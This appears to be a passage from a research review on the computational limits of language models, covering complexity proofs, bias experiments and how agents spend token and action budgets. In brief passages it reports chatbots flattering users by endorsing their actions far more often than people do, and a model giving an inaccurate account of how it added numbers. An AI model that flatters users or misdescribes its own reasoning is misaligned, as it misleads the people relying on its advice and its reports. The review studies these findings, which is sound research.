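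*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a far broader claim. Its theorem concerns an engineer who tries to use examples of what people did in various situations to build a program that behaves as people do. According to a summary by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, learning even an approximate model of human cognition from such examples is NP-hard unless one makes further assumptions about the class of models. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

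The abstract of a talk on the work, published on MathPsych, the Society for Mathematical Psychology's website, concludes that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that any AI systems engineers build in the short run are "at best decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof doesn't establish this. The informal argument is about human behaviour, but the proof allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources are extremely hard to learn from. For example, the situations might be encrypted messages and the right behaviour to reply with the decoded text, so a program that could learn from every source would have to break the code. Human behaviour may be much easier to learn, partly because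 people can't break such codes in their heads.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe mathematically what distinguishes human behaviour from an arbitrary source, and show that human behaviour is still hard to learn. The success of language models suggests that human behaviour has a lot of structure that a program can learn. This success doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues outright, because a system can do well on many tests and still behave unlike a person elsewhere. Even if their theorem applied to human behaviour, it wouldn't identify any particular task that a deployed agent will fail.

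### Worst cases and ordinary use

Like many results in complexity theory, the NP-hardness result concerns the worst case, meaning the inputs a method handles least well. A guarantee that a method always works is false if the method fails on even one input. Suppose a supplier promises that an agent will find the shortest route through any list of cities with 1,000 tokens per city and no tools. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every case of this problem. If they are right, the customer can reject the promise without running a test.

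Proving that an agent must sometimes fail is different from estimating how often it will. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes these two conclusions in the 2023 version of the data bound, which implies both that a calibrated model must make some errors and roughly how many. Most worst-case proofs show only that some failures must occur. For example, a program that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but hardly anyone would notice.

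*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges particular care with diagonal arguments, which construct an input specifically to make a given program fail. Lattimore and Hutter, for example, construct a world that runs a copy of the agent, which an agent that books train tickets is unlikely to encounter.

Other proofs assume an opponent. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), for some collections of languages, an opponent who controls the examples can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct sentence. Ordinary training text doesn't come from such an opponent, but a deployed agent may read web pages and emails written by people who want it to fail. They can keep trying until they find an input it handles badly.

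## Experiments: do language models show human biases?

To test whether language models' everyday judgements are biased in a particular direction, as people's are, researchers give the models questions that psychologists have used to study human judgement for more than fifty years. The proofs in the previous section don't answer this, because they show only that the models must fail on some inputs.

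### How the tests work

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair of questions that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In the first, someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between gaining another $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, someone receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second.

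A model's pair of answers counts as rational if the model takes the certain option both times, and as human-like if it switches the way most people do. Any other pair counts as "other". This definition of rational is slightly stricter than expected utility theory requires, because someone who enjoys risk could gamble both times without breaking any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but would count as "other".

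In the first such tests, published in 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz treated GPT-3 as a participant in psychology experiments. The same year, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues tested models on problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one example, a notebook and a pen cost €2.20 together, and the notebook costs €2 more than the pen. The pen costs 10 cents, but many people say 20. According to *Economía del comportamiento*, a column in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to 86.7% of 150 such problems, while GPT-4 solved 97% of the tasks.

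These results suggest that biases disappear as models improve. Bini and colleagues found that this was true of some biases, while others got stronger.

### Sixteen tasks, a hundred times each

Bini and colleagues gave sixteen tasks to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and collected 100 responses per task from each model. Six of the tasks concern preferences, meaning how much the agent values different outcomes. This table describes the classic human findings and shows the percentage of rational and human-like answers, in that order, from the four largest recent models in the study.

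| Preference task | What people tend to do | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses | Take a certain gain, but gamble to avoid a certain loss | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
| Loss aversion | Refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Small probabilities | Buy both lottery tickets and insurance | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
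| Narrow framing | Cross town to save $5 on a $15 item, but not on a $125 one | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Ambiguity | Prefer known odds to unknown ones | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Discounting | Take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

The ambiguity task, which Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961, produced the most uniform result. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they bet on red or black. No estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both choices, because its 100 balls would have to include fewer than 50 of each color. All four models gave the human-like answer every time.

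The other ten tasks concern beliefs, meaning how likely things are.

| Belief task | What people tend to do | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size, version 1 | Trust small samples as much as large ones | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 88 / 0 |
| Sample size, version 2 | The same | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Sample size, version 3 | The same | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
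| Base rates | Ignore how common each possibility is | 100 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Conjunction | Rate "A and B" as likelier than "A" | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Gambler's fallacy | Expect tails after a run of heads | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Confirmation | Check cases that fit a rule, not ones that could break it | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 24 / 76 |
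| Anchoring | Shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number | 100 / 0 | 43 / 57 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Overprecision | Give ranges that are too narrow | 51 / 49 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Overestimation | Overrate their own score | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |

On average across the tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave rational answers to 2% of the preference questions and all of the belief questions. The figures were 6% and 84% for Claude 3 Opus, 52% and 85% for GPT-4, and 39% and 51% for Llama 3 70B.

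In 52 of the 64 combinations of model and task, all 100 answers fell into the same category. The answers are therefore more like those of one person asked the same question a hundred times than those of a hundred people. They show that the model is consistent on that question, but not that it has a general tendency. GPT-4, for example, was right every time on two versions of the sample-size task and wrong every time on the third.

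This consistency matters when many people use the same model. La Nación observes that human errors vary and partly cancel out, but millions of agents that share a model could all make the same mistake at once.

### Why beliefs and preferences differ

Within each model family, Bini and colleagues compared the large recent model with an older one and with a smaller one from the same generation. The large recent models gave rational answers 41 percentage points more often than the older models on belief tasks, but 23 points less often on preference tasks. They gave rational answers 24 points more often than the smaller models on belief tasks, but 33 points less often on preference tasks.

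A belief task has an answer that a model can work out. In Kahneman and Tversky's hospital problem, one hospital has about 15 births a day and another about 45, and the question is which has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. If boys and girls are equally likely, the smaller hospital has about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25, because small samples vary more. Most people expect no difference. Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models have more data and computing capacity for finding such answers.

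Whether $500 for certain is better than an even chance of $1,000 depends on how much the chooser values money, so calculation alone can't settle it. Bini and colleagues suggest that newer and larger models get their values partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this later stage of training, people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Bini and colleagues didn't test this suggestion.

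The same contrast appeared in two experiments closer to financial work. In the first, models saw a chart of 40 random values and predicted later ones. If 60% of each value carries over to the next and the average is zero, the best prediction after a value of 40 is 24 for the next step and about 3 for five steps ahead. People tend to expect values to persist longer than they do, and the smaller models made the same error. The larger models predicted the next value about as well as possible, but they also made the human error when predicting five steps ahead.

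In the second experiment, models looked at share-price charts and decided how much to invest. People invest more in shares whose most eye-catching price movements are gains. Bini and colleagues report that this influence was stronger in the larger models. But by their main measure, both Gemini models invested less in such shares. The larger one invested only slightly less, which was closer to human behaviour.

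### Telling a model to be rational

If a model's biases came only from the role it adopts, a different instruction should remove them. Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility, which increased rational answers by 4.3 points on preference tasks and 3.3 on belief tasks. Telling them to act as ordinary retail investors reduced rational answers on preference tasks by 3.9 points.

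Longer instructions were no better. On three of the preference tasks, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no reliable effect. Adding a summary of the human errors that Kahneman and Tversky found, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by 29 points.

Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. But the summary also describes what people typically choose, so the models may have copied those choices from it. Testing the models with an equally long text on another subject would help distinguish the two explanations.

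The required format may explain why the four-step procedure didn't help. In the standard prompt, the model must give its choice first, then a confidence level, then a short explanation. Because a model writes one token at a time, its choice can't draw on an explanation it hasn't written yet. If the calculation also came after the choice, it couldn't have affected the choice either. The main results therefore describe answers given without writing out any reasoning first, and none of the twelve models, released between 2022 and 2024, is a reasoning model.

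Each model also had to state whether its reasoning was intuitive or analytical. Answers labelled analytical were 40 points more likely to be rational, but these labels are weak evidence of what happened inside the model. La Nación describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. The model estimated the rough total and worked out the last digit in parallel, but when asked for its method, it described carrying the one.

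### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas to study omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and the dilemmas included assisted suicide and whistleblowing.

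In thirteen moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. In nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as saving water in a drought, the models were more altruistic than people.

A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas and found that most of the models also leaned towards the word "no". To see how a test can separate the two biases, suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time to "Should she report her employer?" and 40% of the time to "Should she keep quiet?" It endorses reporting 10% of the time with the first wording and 40% with the second. If people endorse reporting half the time with either wording, the model's average of 25% shows a lean towards inaction, and the 30-point gap shows a lean towards "no". (These numbers are invented.)

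People showed no such tendency to answer "no". *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the work, lists GPT-4o as an exception. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

The lean towards "no" is more clearly a fault than the preference for inaction. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it may have good moral reasons for often preferring inaction, but nobody can sensibly advise a woman both not to report her employer and not to keep quiet.

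### Agents that shop

Online shops use countdowns and warnings about low stock to hurry people into buying. Jafar Sabbah and Oguz Acar tested whether such methods work on AI shopping agents, using four leading models and thousands of simulated rounds. La Nación reports that scarcity messages, countdowns, crossed-out prices and coupons had no consistent effect and sometimes made the agents less likely to choose the product. Only higher star ratings made them more likely to choose it, while higher prices made them less likely.

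Other features of the page do affect agents. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment with 500 versions of a shop page for each type of product. Each page showed eight products in random positions, with randomly assigned tags such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only 3 Remaining". The experiment also varied prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. If position didn't matter, each place on the page would receive about an eighth of the purchases.

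All the models bought more from the top row, but they favoured different columns, so a seller can't find one best position for every agent. Columbia Business School asks how platforms might make money from rankings if position affects each model differently. The models also tended to avoid sponsored products and choose endorsed ones. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* reports measurable signs that sellers now write product listings with AI agents in mind.

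Language model agents show other weaknesses when they negotiate. La Nación describes an experiment at Kyoto University in which a seller opened with a high price. This anchor left the buying agent worse off with every model tested, although reasoning models were somewhat less affected. In Microsoft Research's Magentic Marketplace, where agents trade with one another, between 80% and 100% of agents accepted the first proposal they received. Simon's house seller accepts the first offer that reaches his aspiration level. With acceptance rates this high, either nearly every first proposal was good enough or the agents had almost no threshold.

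Nearly all the models in the marketplace did worse when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100.

### Errors that people seldom make

Some language model errors depend on details of presentation that hardly affect people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes position bias, where the order of the options affects the answer, from selection bias, where their labels affect it. A model with selection bias might choose whatever is labelled "A", even after the experimenter swaps the options' contents.

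In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models' moral views match people's no longer stand, because how the options were presented had affected the answers.

This is also a problem for tests of human-like bias. If a model tends to choose option B whatever it says, the model will look human when B is the human-like answer. In the pair of questions about gains and losses, a model that always chose B would count as rational, since B was the certain option both times. An experimenter can check for this by running every task with the options in both orders and with several sets of labels.

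Models may also be less likely to change an earlier answer when they can see it. La Nación reports that when Google DeepMind researchers let models reconsider an answer, the models changed it in 13.1% of cases when it was visible and in 34% when it was hidden. People also stick to their decisions, but an engineer can program an agent's harness to hide the first answer before asking for a second.

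### Questions the models may already know

Bini and colleagues used the original wording of famous questions. Textbooks and websites have reprinted these questions with their answers for decades, so a model may recall the answer to the hospital problem without understanding sample sizes. Researchers call this test contamination.

Contamination could even produce the difference between beliefs and preferences. Explanations of the hospital problem give the correct answer, whereas explanations of the two money questions mostly describe what people choose. A model that had memorised both would look rational on the hospital problem and human-like on the money questions.

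Some of the results are hard to explain this way. The random values in the forecasting task were new, so the larger models couldn't have memorised them. Textbooks describe people buying both lottery tickets and insurance, but none of the four large models ever gave that human-like pair of answers.

A better test changes a question so that the memorised answer is wrong. In the hospital problem, the experimenter could ask about days when more than half the babies are boys. With exactly 15 births at one hospital and 45 at the other, a tie is impossible, so the chance is one half at both and "no difference" is the correct answer. A model that recalls the textbook answer will wrongly choose the smaller hospital.

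### Preferences that are not errors

An unusual preference need not be a mistake. Someone who refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 may need the $100 for rent. Dislike of unknown odds is harder to reconcile with expected utility, but some people keep that preference after hearing the argument against it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues for judging a bias by how well it works in practice.

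An agent that acts for someone should be judged by that person's preferences. Avoiding unknown odds is right for a cautious saver who wants to avoid them, but a mistake for a user who doesn't mind them. A model answering a hypothetical question has no user and no money at stake, so its choice is weak evidence of whether it would serve anyone badly.

Researchers can avoid the problem by including an option that is worse in every respect. *Agentic Marketing* (2026), a trial registered by researchers at the University of Chicago, was designed to test whether badges, preselected options and hidden information lead people to choose objectively worse products. The plan also covers AI agents. If an agent pays more for an otherwise identical product because it has a badge, no reasonable preferences explain the purchase.

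### Where the biases come from

Three explanations fit at least part of the evidence.

A model may copy its biases from the human text it was trained on. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, which compares English, Hebrew and Russian, attributes biases partly to training text. This plausibly explains the errors that models share with people, but it doesn't explain well why models leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas when people didn't.

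Later training explains that case better. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot had both moral biases. Dolan reports that the version without later training had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one between old and new models, which differ in size, data and design as well as training. However, it covers only one model family, and a model that answered at random would also show neither bias. To rule this out, researchers need to show that the answers from the version without later training depend on the content of the dilemmas.

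Later training could also explain flattery, since people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. La Nación cites a Stanford study in which eleven chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

Limited computation is the third explanation. It fits the belief tasks, on which larger models do better, and the price negotiations, in which reasoning models resist anchors somewhat better. It is also a plausible reason that models forecast worse five steps ahead than one. But telling the larger models what kind of formula produced the values made their one-step forecasts worse, although it should have made the problem easier. Limited computation also can't explain why larger models make more human-like choices between gambles.

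The biases probably have different sources, and experiments that change one thing at a time could identify them.

| Change | If the bias comes from human text | If it comes from later training | If it comes from limited computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model before its later training | Bias already present | Bias absent | Bias already present |
| Remove examples of the bias from the original text and train again | Bias shrinks | Little change | Little change |
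| Change which answers the later training rewards | Little change | Bias changes | Little change |
| Let the model write more steps before it answers | Little change | Little change | Bias shrinks |

Retraining a large model on different text is very expensive, so researchers would probably have to use small models for the second experiment. The fourth experiment costs little, but its results are harder to interpret than they look. With more steps, a model is more able to recall a textbook answer as well as to calculate one, so the experimenter should use new questions. Later training also affects how well a model uses its intermediate steps, so the experimenter needs to test the model before and after that training, each time with both a small and a large token budget.

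## Experiments: how language models spend a limited budget

A model that answers questions about probability correctly may still use its own computing time badly. Under the value-of-computation rule described earlier, an agent should keep thinking only while another step is likely to improve its decision enough to justify the resources the step uses. Researchers have tested how closely language models follow this rule on single problems, on groups of problems that share a budget, and in searches that have stopped finding anything useful.

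### Choosing a method for one problem

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models puzzles about abstract variables, which are easier to picture as several switches on a panel. A light depends on exactly two of the switches. The model is given the rule, for example that the light is on only when both switches are up, and the results of several trials. It must work out which two switches matter.

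The model can find the right pair of switches in two ways. It can check one pair at a time against every trial, which needs little memory, or it can go through the trials one at a time and cross out every pair that the result rules out, which requires keeping track of the remaining pairs. Three switches form only 3 pairs, but sixteen form 120, and the model needs at least seven trials to tell those apart because six on-or-off results have only 64 possible patterns.

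Hu and colleagues used 3,000 puzzles with 3 to 16 variables and ten logical rules. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Thinking, and their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. Another language model classified the method used in each answer. Its labels matched human labels in 86% of 100 checked examples.

With three variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number of variables grew, they shifted towards elimination. The DeepSeek models shifted less, and the Qwen models hardly at all, when the rule was XOR (the light is on when exactly one of the two switches is up) or its opposite.

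Hu and colleagues attribute the exception to how quickly elimination shrinks the list of possible pairs. Suppose eight of sixteen switches are up and the light is on. That leaves 28 of the 120 pairs if the rule is "both up", but 64 if it is "exactly one up", so elimination seems less worth the memory it takes under the second rule.

That explanation leaves out the trials in which the light is off. With eight switches up at random, those trials leave 92 possible pairs under the "both up" rule and 56 under "exactly one up". Across all trials, the average is about 77 pairs under "both up" and 60 under "exactly one up", so elimination should work at least as well under "exactly one up". Memory may explain the difference better. After a trial with the light on, an agent using the "both up" rule can keep a list of eight switches, but under "exactly one up" it has to remember which switches can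 go with which.

Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality is "an emergent property of inference-time scaling itself", because the models changed their method even though their training did not explicitly reward them for saving computation. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Hu and colleagues set no budget and did not measure how much computation each method would have used on the same puzzle. They would need to make each model use both methods on puzzles of every size, then check whether the model, when free to choose, switches near the point where elimination becomes the better use of computation.

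The models may instead have learned this shift by imitating human writing, since people often solve small puzzles by trying every possibility and larger ones by elimination. The shift was also far from complete. The number of pairs and the number of trials together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where zero means that they don't help predict the method. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that models may write longer answers because they have trouble keeping track of information, not because they are allocating effort deliberately.

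The extra writing improved accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to perfect under every rule. DeepSeek-V3 got worse at the "exactly one up" puzzles as the number of variables grew, and when it had to answer immediately, it failed on all but the smallest puzzles.

Training with an explicit penalty can make reasoning more efficient. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), penalizing inefficient reasoning raised an audio model's best accuracy slightly, from 76.5% to 77.1%, with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. A comparison model trained with standard reinforcement learning showed no clear benefit from longer reasoning, so rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably teach a model how long to reason.

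### Puzzles that became too long

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

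"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds failed almost every time.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they began to fail they wrote less, although they had up to 64,000 tokens available. Shojaee and colleagues treat this drop as a sign of a fundamental limit. It could also be a sensible use of effort, because more thinking has no value if a puzzle is beyond the model. To show that stopping early was a mistake, the experimenters would have to make the models continue and find that they solved more puzzles.

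The waste on easy puzzles is clearer. The models often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones.

Lawsen (2025) argues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that many of the failures came from the design of the tests. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The first objection is that the solutions are very long, since Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. The last column below adds a calculation of how often a model would finish without a mistake if it got each move right 99.9% of the time.

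| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost none |

The limit of 64,000 tokens makes it impossible to list all the moves for 15 disks, but it doesn't explain the main result, because most models were already failing with nine disks. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models chose to cut their answers short. In one run posted online, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long, but a single run doesn't show how often this happened.

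Rare slips explain only part of the decline. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which gives a model more chances to slip, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and went wrong within the first 50 with twelve.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than list the moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the method in the prompt didn't improve the models' results. The two findings are compatible because the models knew how to solve the puzzle, or could read how to, but couldn't reliably write out hundreds of moves.

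Another objection concerns a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking certain rules. Shojaee and colleagues marked the models wrong for not solving versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. This was an error, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger versions.

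A model that followed the instructions for a block-stacking puzzle may also have wasted much of its budget. The instructions asked for the shortest solution, which is NP-hard to find, but any valid solution was marked correct.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the points at which they failed are probably a poor guide to where current models would fail. In the chained maths problems described earlier, GPT-6 Astra usually got all 16 problems in a chain right in a single call. That is far fewer steps than the 255 moves needed for eight disks, but each step required its own calculation.

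### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Thinking for longer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. As an invented example, suppose each extra round of reasoning corrects 5% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. A model that starts with 40% of its answers right rises to 42.2% after one more round, while one that starts at 90% falls to 88.7%. With enough rounds, both approach 71%, so extra reasoning improves accuracy on questions hard enough that the model starts below that level, and lowers it on easier ones.

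Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for cases where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. Standard arithmetic tests showed no such fall, so they built five tasks designed to produce one and added 15 tasks related to safety. They counted a fall only if accuracy changed by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap, with a similar threshold for numerical predictions. Because of how they chose the tasks, their results show that the problem exists but not how common it is in ordinary use.

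On most tasks where larger models do worse, longer reasoning did not make models do worse. Engineers who have tested a model for problems that come with size therefore still need to test for problems that come with longer reasoning.

Extra reasoning can also fail simply because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, as in the birthday example in the section on proofs. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning does not yet improve results on tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

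### Six problems, one budget

An agent working on a single problem loses little by overthinking unless someone charges for the tokens. But if several problems share a budget, every token the agent uses on one is unavailable for the others.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *R³-Bench*, gave models contests of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without labels. The researchers first measured how much each model normally used on a contest, then allowed it 20% or 80% of that amount. The budget was a number of tokens when the model had no tools, and a number of actions, such as running a program, when it worked as an agent.

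To see what a better allocation could achieve, Wang and colleagues also ran each problem alone, five times at each of five budgets. They then looked for the split that would have produced the most correct answers. Suppose a model has 40 units for three problems, with these success rates:

| Problem | With 10 units | With 20 units | With 40 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 80% | 80% |
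| C | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The best split gives 20 units each to A and B, for an average of 1.8 correct answers. A model that spends everything on C averages 0.6.

The best split of the budget in hindsight beat the model's own performance in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons covered six models, three subjects, two budgets and two versions. For example, with 20% of its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 1.38 of six programming problems, against 3.12 for the best split.

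No agent could have made that split, because it depends on success rates that the agent doesn't know when it starts. The method also inflates the result, since it picks the highest of several rates, each measured over only five runs. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems, the higher of the two measured rates will average about 62%.

An equal split is a fairer comparison, because any agent could adopt one. With 80% of normal tokens and no tools, it outperformed three of the six models according to Wang and colleagues' abstract, and four according to their results section. But they calculated its score from solo runs of each problem instead of running it, and counted a problem as solved if any of the 25 runs had succeeded within a sixth of the budget. By this rule, a problem that the model solves only one time in ten would count as solved 93% of the time, if all the runs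 stayed within that limit.

In the strongest comparison, the researchers tested two rules in new runs on three agents with 20% of their usual actions. The first rule required the agent to try each of the six problems once before taking a second action that counted against its budget on any problem. The second rule kept this requirement and also limited rechecking of an unchanged answer once the agent had tried all six. The scores are the average number of correct answers out of six.

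| Agent | Subject | Paid actions | No rule | Try each first | Also limit rechecks | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Maths | 2 | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Programming | 7 | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Abstract | 2 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2 | Maths | 3 | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | Programming | 7 | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
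| GLM-5.2 | Abstract | 2 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Hy-3 | Maths | 2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| Hy-3 | Programming | 8 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| Hy-3 | Abstract | 2 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

At least one rule helped in six of the nine rows, and both rules helped all three agents with programming. Wang and colleagues suggest that programming benefits because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work is likely to be worthwhile.

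The budgets may provide a simpler explanation. In programming, the budget allowed enough actions to try all six problems. In the other subjects it allowed only two or three, so the limit on rechecks could never take effect. Yet adding the limit changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score in abstract reasoning by 0.40, so differences of that size can come from chance or from the wording of the instructions. The gains in programming for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are larger and more convincing.

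DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve more than four maths problems with two budgeted actions because thinking didn't count against the budget in this version. Only actions that computed something did, so this version tested how agents ration their tools, not their reasoning.

Performance by problem order is further evidence of poor allocation that doesn't depend on hindsight. Without tools, every model did worse on the last problem than on the first, although the order was random. With 20% of the usual tokens, models spent between 21% and 53% of their output on the first problem, depending on the model, compared with 17% under an even split. Half the problems were easy, so a model that got stuck on the first one probably missed points it could have earned on easier ones.

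When agents missed a problem that the best split would have given actions to, the usual reason depended on the size of the budget. With a 20% budget, most of the agents had used their actions on other problems. With an 80% budget, they more often stopped after making partial progress. Four of the six agents changed their approach in response to new evidence in 38% to 63% of runs, while the other two, Hy-3 and GPT-5.5, never did.

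Prompt length wasn't the main cause. When Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked for only one answer, accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

Some of the low scores are not very informative because the token budgets were so small. Wang and colleagues turned off reasoning for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which made their normal answers very short. At the lower budget, GPT-5.5 therefore had 36 tokens for six abstract problems, or six per problem, which is hardly enough to write the answers down. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 15,500 tokens for the same task.

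### Giving up on a search

An agent with a single question still has to decide when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose search tool had stopped working. Each question required two facts from a small collection of documents, and the agent had eight actions, including its final answer. In some runs, every search returned an irrelevant paragraph. In others, the tool recovered after one, two or three failures, so giving up at once was not always right.

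After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model there whether the result was useful or useless, so the agent never saw the question. When the tool had failed, every model whose judgements they recorded called the tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five judgements of "useless" in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Most of the time, they kept searching until they had no actions left.

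In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every search result irrelevant and recalled part of the answer at the sixth step, but it kept searching until its budget ran out. It reached five useless results on each of 284 questions and answered only one of those questions unprompted. When the harness made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 right.

The agents' behaviour was partly excusable at first, because their instructions didn't mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. They might also have expected further searches to work, so Zhang and colleagues asked some of the models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443.

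Testing whether an agent stops because of the evidence is harder than it looks. One could compare how often it stops after five failures and after one. But an agent that always answers at its sixth action would pass this test without paying any attention to the results. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of history at the same step:

- **(a)** The agent has judged every result so far useless.
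- **(b)** It has judged the latest result useless, but an earlier one useful.

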